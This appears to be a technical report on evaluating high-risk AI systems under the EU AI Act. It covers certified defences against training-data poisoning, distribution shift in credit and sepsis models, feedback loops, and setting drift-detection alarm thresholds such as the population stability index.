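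A system may resist far more poisoning than its certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack that altered 10% of the examples used to teach models which answers people prefer. In the case where the attack worked best, a vote of 20 models cut its success rate from 49% to 6%, although a certificate for 20 models can cover at most ten changes. But the attack was not designed to defeat voting. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) likewise reports that an attack built for a single model did little damage to a vote, and it describes attacks tailored to voting as an open problem.

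Voting does not always help when an attack exceeds the certified budget. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested several defences for malware detectors, including a vote of five models, against an attack that succeeded 92% of the time without any defence. The defences gave only limited protection. A vote of five models can certify at most two changes, so a provider relying on it against larger attacks would have to test it like any other defence.

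### Small models for tabular data

Certificates suit many high-risk systems better than they suit image networks or language models, because these systems are much smaller. Suppose a bank has 500,000 loan records and uses a type of model that predicts well when trained on 1,000. It could train 500 models, each on a separate 1,000 records. If all of them agreed on an applicant, the bank could certify that decision against up to 250 inserted or deleted records. Each model would train in a fraction of the usual time, and 500 small models can score an application quickly.

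Voting also works with any training program that always gives the same result on the same data, including the gradient-boosting programs that many lenders use. Some simpler models don't need a vote, because researchers can calculate certificates directly from how the model works. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) lists decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, as the models for which researchers could already do this. For decision trees, this work goes back at least to *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019).

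Certificates also exist for predicted amounts. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the median of the models' predictions instead of a vote. If 101 models estimate the loss on a loan and 90 of the estimates are below €5,000, an attacker has to corrupt at least 40 of those 90 models to move the median above €5,000. In the best results, the method guaranteed that 50% of test predictions would stay within a set error if 1% of the training data was corrupt, and 30% if 4% was. In some experiments, the attacker could only delete records.

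Published evidence on credit or hiring data is thin, but the guarantees are likely to be weaker for rare outcomes. If 5% of borrowers default, a part with 1,000 records contains only about 50 defaulters. The models will probably disagree more about defaulters than about reliable borrowers, so the certified budgets would be smallest for the cases that cost the bank most.

Even a small budget can be useful, because a certificate that covers a single insertion rules out the one-record attack that Alparslan used against random forests. A bank can also split the data to suit the threat. If it puts all of a broker's records in the same part, a dishonest broker can change only one vote, however many records they invent. The vote of 140 to 90 would then survive 25 dishonest brokers. This works only if the bank verifies who sent each record and has enough brokers to fill the parts, and it means that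 each model is trained on only some brokers' customers.

### Certified accuracy as a pass mark

Article 9(8) requires a metric with a threshold that the provider can fix in advance, and certified accuracy has this form. A standard could require, for example, 85% certified accuracy against an attacker who inserts up to 100 examples into the training data. Unlike an attack success rate, the result would not depend on the tester's skill.

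The budget must cover all the poisoned records in the training data. If a broker can add 100 records each quarter and the bank trains on three years of data, a single dishonest broker could insert 1,200 poisoned records. With the ordinary splitting rule, the bank would need at least 2,400 models to certify against that many. Limiting each broker to fewer records may cost less than training so many models.

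A pass mark for overall certified accuracy would also be easy to game. Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that a classifier that gives everyone the same answer can earn a certificate for every case. They write mainly about attacks on a finished model's inputs, but the problem is just as serious for poisoning. If 5% of applicants default, a system that approves everyone has 95% certified accuracy at any poison budget and catches no defaulters. The standard would therefore need a second pass mark for the share of defaulters that the system provably catches. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the word "guarantee" can give users a false sense of security, since a certificate covers only the assumed kind of attack.

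The proof for each test case is exact, but the cases are still a sample, so a test score of exactly 85% does not establish an overall rate of 85%.

Certified accuracy could work as a pass mark for small models that a provider trains from scratch on data whose sources it controls. A provider that reached the mark would have little reason to run attack tests for the type and amount of poisoning the proof covers, though it would still need them for larger amounts and other kinds of attack. The mark should not be compulsory for every high-risk system. A low certified accuracy may only mean that the proof is loose, and a provider of medical-imaging software might have to accept many more wrong diagnoses to raise it. Providers that cannot reach the mark without making their systems much less accurate should be able to rely on attack tests instead.

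## Why do deployed models lose accuracy, and by how much?

A certificate against poisoning does not protect a model from training data that are genuine but out of date. A credit-scoring model could be provably robust to a hundred false records and still misjudge many people who apply after a recession, because they repay differently from the borrowers in its training data.

### Three ways the data can change

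Let $x$ be what the bank knows about an applicant and $y$ the outcome, repayment or default. The probability of any combination of the two is

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, changes. In label shift, the share of each outcome, $P(y)$, changes. In concept shift, usually called concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, $P(y\mid x)$, changes.

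Suppose the bank knows only whether an applicant's debts are high or low. Of 1,000 past borrowers, 800 had low debts and 5% of those 800 defaulted, while 200 had high debts and 80% of those 200 defaulted. The model therefore predicts repayment for low debts and default for high debts. The table shows how it does on 1,000 new applicants after each kind of shift.

| Situation | High-debt applicants | Defaulters | Accuracy | Share of defaulters caught |
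|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 200 | 92% | 80% |
| Inputs change | 500 | 425 | 87.5% | 94% |
| Share of outcomes changes | 350 | 400 | 89% | 80% |
| Link changes | 200 | 200 | 76% | 40% |

In the second row, the bank has started to advertise to people with high debts. Each group defaults at the same rate as before, so the model's rule is still the best one available and retraining would not help. Accuracy falls only because more applicants now have high debts, and their defaults are harder to predict.

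In the third row, a recession has doubled the number of defaulters, but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. The yes-or-no predictions hold up fairly well. But the default rate among low-debt applicants has risen from 5% to 12%, so a bank that still sets its interest rates for a 5% risk will lose money. The change in the share of defaulters has also altered $P(y\mid x)$, so the three kinds of shift overlap. Gardner and colleagues note that nearly all real shifts mix these kinds in unknown proportions.

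In the last row, 15% of people with low debts now default because of layoffs, while a relief scheme has cut the default rate among people with high debts to 40%. The numbers of high-debt applicants and defaults are unchanged, but the model is now less accurate than predicting repayment for everyone, which would be right 80% of the time. Monitoring the inputs would not detect this, so the bank has to compare individual predictions with outcomes, which can take years to arrive for a loan.

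Retraining would recover only four of the 16 lost percentage points. With default rates of 15% and 40%, the most accurate rule is to predict repayment for everyone, because debt is now a weaker predictor of repayment. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the model is out of date, that the cases have become harder to predict, or both. To separate these causes, a tester can train a second model on recent data and compare both models on the same recent cases.

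### How benchmarks imitate change

An ordinary test holds back randomly chosen records, so the test data come from the same period and places as the training data. A benchmark for distribution shift splits the data by date, site or group instead. For example, it might use earlier years for training and later years for testing, or some hospitals for training and others for testing.

The right split between training and test data depends on how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same payment records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can split the records at random, because those transactions come from the same pool as the training data. The other wants to stop new fraud and has to test on later transactions, because a random split would overstate how well the model will work in use.

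For a model $f$, Gardner and colleagues define the shift gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{Acc}}=\text{Acc}(f,\text{shifted data})-\text{Acc}(f,\text{familiar data}).$$

Neither test uses records from training, so the gap does not include the usual drop between training and testing.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that did very well on artificial shifts still had large gaps on natural ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests models on data from later years, and TableShift (Gardner and colleagues) tests them on spreadsheet-style data from other groups. The table gives the accuracy losses of ordinary models on Wild-Time and TableShift.

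| Task | Difference between training and test data | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | Before 1970, then after | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013, then later years | 18.0 (AUC) |
| Readmission to hospital | 2008–2013, then later years | 11.7 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2015, then 2016–2017 | 4.0 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of borrower's risk | 22.6 |
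| Readmission of diabetic patients | How the patient was admitted | 5.9 |
| High income | Region | 1.3 |

Most rows measure accuracy, but for deaths in hospital, Yao and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher risk score than one who survives. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The hospital model's AUC fell from 90.9% to 72.9% on average, and to 65.8% in its worst period. Results for later years varied a lot between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

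The home-equity figure is closest to credit scoring, but it does not measure drift over time. Gardner and colleagues separated borrowers by an outside estimate of their risk, which creates a much sharper change than a lender would normally see from one year to the next. The portrait task is closest to biometrics. None of the three benchmarks includes a hiring system.

These losses are also not typical, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance, and Gardner and colleagues included only those with a statistically significant gap. Their benchmarks show how large a loss can be but don't measure how often models lose accuracy.

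Special training methods did little to help. None of the 13 approaches in Wild-Time was consistently better than ordinary training. In TableShift, methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted data by lowering accuracy on familiar data, not by raising it on shifted data. A provider judged only on this gap could therefore improve its result by making its model less accurate on familiar data.

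A benchmark can test a model only on changes that have already happened. Yao and colleagues mention a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the true number, and a test in 2008 could not have included data from 2013. A provider can still test a model on the most difficult past period it has data for, but the next recession may affect different borrowers from the last one.

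### Ageing in stable conditions

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models get worse over time even without abrupt changes in the outcome they predict. The study used 32 datasets without such changes, covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. It combined each dataset with four types of model, which gave 128 pairs.

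For each pair, they simulated about 20,000 releases. They picked a random release date $t_0$, trained the model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from $dT$ days after release. They then divided the later error by the error at release:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so a ratio of 2 means the MSE has doubled.

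Performance declined as the model aged in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. In some cases, the typical error stayed reasonable but errors became much more variable, which an average would hide. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear model stayed accurate. A provider therefore cannot safely copy a retraining schedule from someone who uses a different type of model, even for the same task.

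The 91% figure is the share of pairs that got worse and does not measure how much worse they got. None of the tasks was a high-risk use such as credit scoring or diagnosis, and all the models predicted quantities instead of choosing between classes. The study is good evidence that ageing is common, but it does not give a rate that a bank could apply to its own model.

### Recent evidence from lending

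Two studies from 2026 measured drift in credit models directly. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) used loans from LendingClub, a US online lending platform. It trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% in the 2013 loans to 23.3% in the 2016 loans.

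The models ranked borrowers about as well as before. The best one, a gradient-boosting model, had an AUC of 65.2% on held-back loans from 2013 and 65.9% on loans from 2016. But the predicted probabilities were now wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. If the bank approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a fixed threshold, an error of that size changes who gets a loan.

Shoeibi and colleagues reduced this error by 64% to 93% by shifting all the predictions so that their average matched the 2016 default rate. A lender could not have done this at the time, because the correction uses outcomes that were not yet known. The researchers also trained new models on 2016 loans, but their AUC was only 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than that of the old models on the same test loans, so the old models still ranked borrowers almost as well as the new ones.

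Another metric in the study, the Brier score, could give a false impression of drift. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), so a higher score is worse. The score rose from about 0.13 to 0.175. But simply predicting each year's default rate, $p$, for everyone would give a score of $p(1-p)$, which rose from 0.132 to 0.179. The higher default rate alone could therefore account for nearly all the increase. A provider using the Brier score to measure drift would need to compare it with this baseline.

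The cause of the higher default rate is uncertain. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running when it was compiled, which may have made defaults look more common among newer loans. Shoeibi and colleagues also altered labels in the 2016 data to check how large a change their method could detect. The method responded clearly only when they altered 9.2% of the labels, and only for one type of model, so their results do not rule out subtler concept drift.

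*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) found a larger loss over a longer period. It appears to use the same collection of loans, with 1.35 million issued between 2007 and 2018. A model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 60.8% over the next nine years. Retraining every year on the previous three years of loans raised the average to 66.1%. Random guessing scores 50%, so the model that was never updated had about a third less ranking ability than the retrained one.

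The difference between the studies may come from the age of the models, since one was three years old and the other up to nine. The frozen model was also trained on data from a short, unusual period that included the financial crisis. The simulation probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because it assumes that a lender knows the outcomes of all loans issued in one year by the start of the next. Many borrowers who will default have not yet done so by then.

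### The Epic sepsis model

Buyers of a model can struggle to tell whether it has got worse or was never as good as its developer reported. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US maker of medical-records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUC was 63%, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

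Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Changing the definition of the outcome changes $P(y\mid x)$ even if the patients stay the same. The study is therefore strong evidence that a hospital should test a model on its own patients, but it does not measure drift over time.

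Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC was 65% to 84% for the old version and 82% to 92% for the new one, which each health system had fine-tuned on its own records.

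Even after fine-tuning, hospitals needed different alarm thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The threshold for catching 60% of cases was a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Measured accuracy also depends on what the tester counts. The figures of 82% to 92% count each hospital visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score separately, asking whether sepsis would occur later in the stay, the AUC was 72% to 83%. A provider that switched methods between two tests could hide a real decline or create an apparent one.

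### Can familiar data predict performance after a shift?

A provider cannot test a model on future data before release, but the model's accuracy on familiar data may help predict its accuracy when the data shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared many image models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. The pattern held for satellite and wildlife images but was weaker for tissue samples from different hospitals.

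Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 types of model for spreadsheet-style data. Two models can keep their order while both lose 20 points, so this correlation does not mean that the loss is small or constant. Gardner and colleagues could explain about 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data when they also accounted for how much the share of each outcome had changed. A bank does not know next year's default rate, but it can calculate its model's accuracy at several possible rates. The model in the earlier example catches 80% of defaulters and correctly identifies 95% of repayers. If 40% of borrowers default and nothing else changes, its accuracy will be $0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.95$, or 89%.

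The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can fail when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose customers of one bank branch rarely default because its manager turns away risky applicants. A model that uses the branch to predict defaults will do well in testing, then fail when the manager leaves. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that averages can conceal this problem. They trained thousands of models, searched the shifted data, and found groups of similar cases on which the models most accurate on familiar data were often wrong, even where accuracy on the whole dataset followed the usual pattern.

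Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that when training data combines wrong labels with irrelevant input features, the models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate after the data shifts. Errors in the training labels, whether from carelessness or poisoning, could therefore make a model more vulnerable to drift without showing up as low accuracy in the release test.

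The choice of benchmark may also make the correlation look more reliable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks omit the shifts in which shortcuts do harm. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's performance under shift failed on datasets with strong shortcuts.

The ranking of models can also change with how the data are split into training and test sets. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that models that look up similar past records are very competitive on randomly split data but get markedly worse when the test data come from a later period than the training data. *Beyond IID* compares 11 models on 142 datasets with random, date-based and group-based splits. Tabular foundation models did best on small and randomly split datasets,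 but older types of model still did better when the test cases came from new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. A provider that chooses its model with a random split may therefore choose the wrong one.

### When a model changes its own data

A deployed model can also change the world it makes predictions about, through the feedback loops named in Article 15(4). Lenders are especially exposed to these loops because they learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan.

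1. A bank sorts applicants by occupation and lends to 50 people in each group every year. Every applicant in every group has a 15% chance of defaulting, which the bank considers acceptable.
2. At the end of the year, the bank retrains its model on the latest loans. The model refuses any group in which more than 20% of them defaulted, meaning at least 11 of the 50. By bad luck alone, this happens to about 12% of groups.
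3. The refused groups get no loans the next year and produce no new repayment records. The model has nothing to correct its mistake with, so it keeps refusing them.
4. Bad luck then removes about 12% of the remaining groups each year.

After five retrainings, the bank is refusing $1-0.88^5$, or about 47%, of the groups, although all of them have always been equally risky. If it had kept lending to all of them, about 12% would have looked too risky in any one year, and most of those would have looked fine the next. The bank would not see the problem in its own figures, since about 15% of the loans it grants still default. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a group that the model wrongly rates as safe will soon produce defaults.

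Real lenders usually keep older records and use data on one group to make predictions about similar groups, which would slow the loop. A bank could also break the loop by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, though this would cause some extra defaults. Reject inference instead estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, but the bank cannot check the assumptions behind these estimates without lending to some of those applicants. The two LendingClub studies also cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid, because their data include only loans that the platform granted.

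In medicine, a warning can change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops organ failure, the hospital records no sepsis. A model retrained on such records may underestimate the risk for similar patients and fail to raise the alarm. An alarm can also add cases to the records. The 2026 validation study counted an infection as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts both can help turn a borderline patient into a recorded case.

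Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels in all four health systems after the new version went live. This is some evidence against a strong effect, but the two effects could cancel out, and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old version. A hospital can get a cleaner baseline by first running a new model silently, with its warnings hidden from doctors and no other sepsis alarm in use, so that the model cannot influence the outcomes recorded in that period.

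## How is drift detected, and where should the alarm be set?

To check whether its credit-scoring model still works, a bank has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. Banks usually define default as three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), so a full check of this month's predictions takes a year. Operators therefore also monitor data they can see immediately, such as applicants' incomes and the model's scores. For each, they set an alarm level, the value at which someone must investigate or act.

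### What an operator can monitor

Comparing predictions with outcomes gives the most direct evidence of drift. Where outcomes aren't routinely available, the operator can pay to have some cases labelled. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays an AI system has cleared. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) presents a way to choose cases so that fewer labels are needed.

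Small samples make drift hard to detect from outcomes. If 100 borrowers each have a 5% risk of default, the bank expects five defaults, but would see nine or more by chance about 6% of the time. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that an unrepresentative sample is worse. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women. The check gives an accuracy of about 91%, even if nine in ten patients are now women and the true accuracy is about 81%.

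An operator can instead compare incoming data with the training data, which doesn't require known outcomes. This can reveal a change within days, but it misses any change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and it raises alarms over harmless changes. The operator can also try to estimate the model's current accuracy from new inputs and predictions and older records with known outcomes. The reliability of this estimate depends on how well its assumptions about what has changed hold.

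### Why accuracy without labels takes an assumption

In the earlier example of applicants with high or low debts, layoffs and a relief scheme cut the model's accuracy from 92% to 76%, while the number of high-debt applicants stayed at 200 in 1,000. A method that estimates accuracy using only inputs and predictions would give the same estimate before and after, so it must be wrong by at least 8 percentage points in one of the two cases.

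*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. Collecting more inputs does not help. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, more inputs show more precisely who is applying, but not how those people's outcomes have changed.

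The usual assumption is that people with the same inputs still have the same outcomes, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The operator can then reweight the old labelled records to resemble the new applicants:

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

If 350 of the next 1,000 applicants have high debts, each old high-debt record gets a weight of 350/200, or 1.75, and each low-debt record a weight of 650/800, or 0.81. The estimated accuracy is then just under 90%, and the bank would expect about 313 defaults. But the earlier recession example also had 350 high-debt applicants, and 400 of the 1,000 applicants defaulted. Both explanations fit the same inputs, so the bank would have to decide which to believe.

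Other methods use the model's confidence in its own predictions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several of these methods on altered CIFAR-10 images. Their estimates of sensitivity (the share of a class that the model finds) and precision (the share of its predictions of that class that are right) were off by about 8 to 42 percentage points on average. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models. If models that agreed on familiar cases start to disagree on new ones, they can't all be right. This method raised few false alarms under harmless shifts, including on hospital data, but it could miss drift if the models all learned the same outdated rule and kept agreeing.

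### The population stability index

Banks most often monitor their data with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides a variable, such as the credit score, into $B$ bins and compares the share of people in each bin when it built the model, $q_j$, with the share now, $p_j$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{B}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. Suppose four bins each held 25% of applicants and now hold 35, 25, 25 and 15%. The two unchanged bins contribute nothing, and the index is

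$$0.10\ln\frac{0.35}{0.25}-0.10\ln\frac{0.15}{0.25}\approx 0.034+0.051=0.085.$$

Under the usual thresholds, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. The bank in this example would therefore do nothing, even if the bin that grew by 40% contains its riskiest applicants.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without reference to error rates, although a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the US Federal Reserve.

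The marks ignore sample size. Two samples from exactly the same population will differ a little by chance, and with $n$ people in one and $m$ in the other, the average PSI is roughly

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With ten bins and two samples of 200, this is $9\times 0.01$, or 0.09. The table uses the same large-sample approximation to show how far chance alone can move the ten-bin index.

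| People in each sample | Average PSI | Chance of reaching 0.1 | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | Almost none | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Almost none | 0.0034 |

Potgieter and colleagues simulated comparisons with a fixed reference population. With ten bins and 50 current borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of cases even though nothing had changed. When they introduced a real change with a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of cases with 50 borrowers and in 0.03% with 500. Lewis's scheme calls only for investigation at a true value of 0.1, so a bank with 50 borrowers would often rebuild its model unnecessarily, while a bank with 500 almost never would.

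Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found the same problem in daily monitoring. He drew a batch of census records from an unchanging population every day for 30 days and set the alarm at a PSI of 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 1.6 days on average with 200, and on none with 300.

A bank can use simulation to set an alarm level that suits its sample size. In du Pisanie and colleagues' method, the bank draws many samples of that size from the old distribution, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the alarm at the value that only 5% of them exceed. But in a large bank, this makes the alarm too sensitive. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. A standard statistical test finds the change highly significant, but the PSI is only about 0.0001 and no lender would care. Potgieter and colleagues instead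 propose testing whether the share in any bin has changed by more than a tolerance the bank has chosen, such as five percentage points. This is better than either a fixed threshold or a test for any change, because the bank has to decide how large a shift matters.

### False alarms add up

A system that checks 100 features every day at the 5% level will raise about five false alarms a day if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and the whole system raises about one every 20 days. However, real changes also have to be larger, or last longer, before the system detects them. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but his results for stable data are identical with and without it, so they do not support that conclusion.

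Dividing the significance threshold by the number of features also does not correct for repeating the test every day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate. The test kept to that rate when run once but soon exceeded it when repeated as data arrived. They propose a sequential test that an operator can check as often as it likes, and that does not raise an alarm for shifts that leave the model no worse.

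1. The operator uses held-back records to calculate an upper limit, $U$, on the model's error rate at release.
2. It chooses a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, for example five percentage points.
3. As outcomes arrive, it updates a lower limit, $L_t$, on the error rate in use. The calculation makes this limit wide enough to hold at all times together with high probability.
4. It raises the alarm when $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

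If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the operator chooses. The operator could also replace $U+\varepsilon$ with an absolute limit, such as the model's pass mark.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit-reading network on images they had blurred, scribbled on or moved off-centre. A person would notice all of these changes, but only moving the digits consistently harmed the network's performance and triggered the alarm. In their simulations, 1,000 held-back records left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the error rate at release. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm therefore went off only when the lower limit on the current error rate was 7.5 points above the rate measured at release.

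The test needs some true outcomes, though they can arrive late. It can also be slow when conditions change after a long stable period, because it tracks the average error since release. Suppose a model makes 8% errors on its first 10,000 cases and 20% from then on. With a tolerance of five points, the average must pass 13%, which takes about another 7,100 cases. Starting a new test every day solves this but weakens the guarantee, because the average time to a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least $1/\delta$ days. That is 20 days if $\delta$ is 5%, so an operator that wants 1,000 days has to set $\delta$ to 0.1%.

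Later methods need fewer known outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many unlabelled cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the labels after release with a second model's predictions of where the deployed model is likely to be wrong. A bank could use this second method while it waits for loans to mature, but the second model can also go out of date.

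### Do detectors catch harmful drift?

Kore and colleagues tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. Their model screened for 14 conditions, and its average AUC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. A detector that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones did detect the change, though with a delay. They conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of data drift. For an operator mainly concerned with wrong diagnoses, the same result shows that a large change in the data can leave measured performance intact. However, the performance measurement may be unreliable because software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote them.

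The detector's sensitivity varied, and nobody could explain why. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Detection also depended on sample size. When the researchers added male patients, the detector needed 4,000 images to detect a 40% shift, and with 500 images it never detected one. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

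Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a drift detector on a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The detector used only the model's outputs. It raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. These shifts made predictions worse for some groups, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 12 points. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test. This is better evidence for detectors than the Ontario study, because the alarms coincided with worse predictions.

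In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (October 2026) separate the two questions more cleanly by comparing two monitors. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by making them darker or blurrier, and gave them to two public models. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of tests, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal representation only in directions that the models' last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six of these harmless cases, and the output monitor in none.

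The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted the rise in the Brier score, while monitoring the internal representation better predicted losses in AUC. The two models were weaker than the study's own minimum standard, but two better models showed the same difference between the monitors. An operator therefore has to decide which loss matters before choosing what to monitor.

Other common detectors also differ widely. In Singh's study, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, caught a 20-year shift in age on up to 90% of days, with less than one false alarm a month. A method that trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones caught it on at most 46% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features together, caught almost nothing with its default settings, though both Canadian studies used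 it in their detectors. These rankings may not hold elsewhere. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) reproduces earlier evaluations and finds that their results depend on the choice of model, test procedure and metric, which makes them hard to compare.

### Choosing the alarm level

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European authorities encourage monitoring of medical AI but do not specify how to detect drift. An operator setting an alarm threshold has to weigh how often it can tolerate false alarms against how long it can tolerate undetected drift.

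Suppose a hospital checks 400 of a model's predictions each month. Normally 8% of them (32) are wrong, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 12% (48). The table shows what happens at three alarm levels.

| Errors that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the rise in a given month | Average time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 year | 91% | 1.1 months |
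| 44 | 4 years | 75% | 1.3 months |
| 48 | 24 years | 52% | 1.9 months |

An alarm set at 48 errors, the number expected at the error rate the hospital wants to catch, would miss the rise almost half the time in any one month. With less data, the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection is worse. If the hospital checks only 100 predictions a month, an alarm set at 14 errors would go off falsely about once every three years but take over three months on average to catch the same rise.

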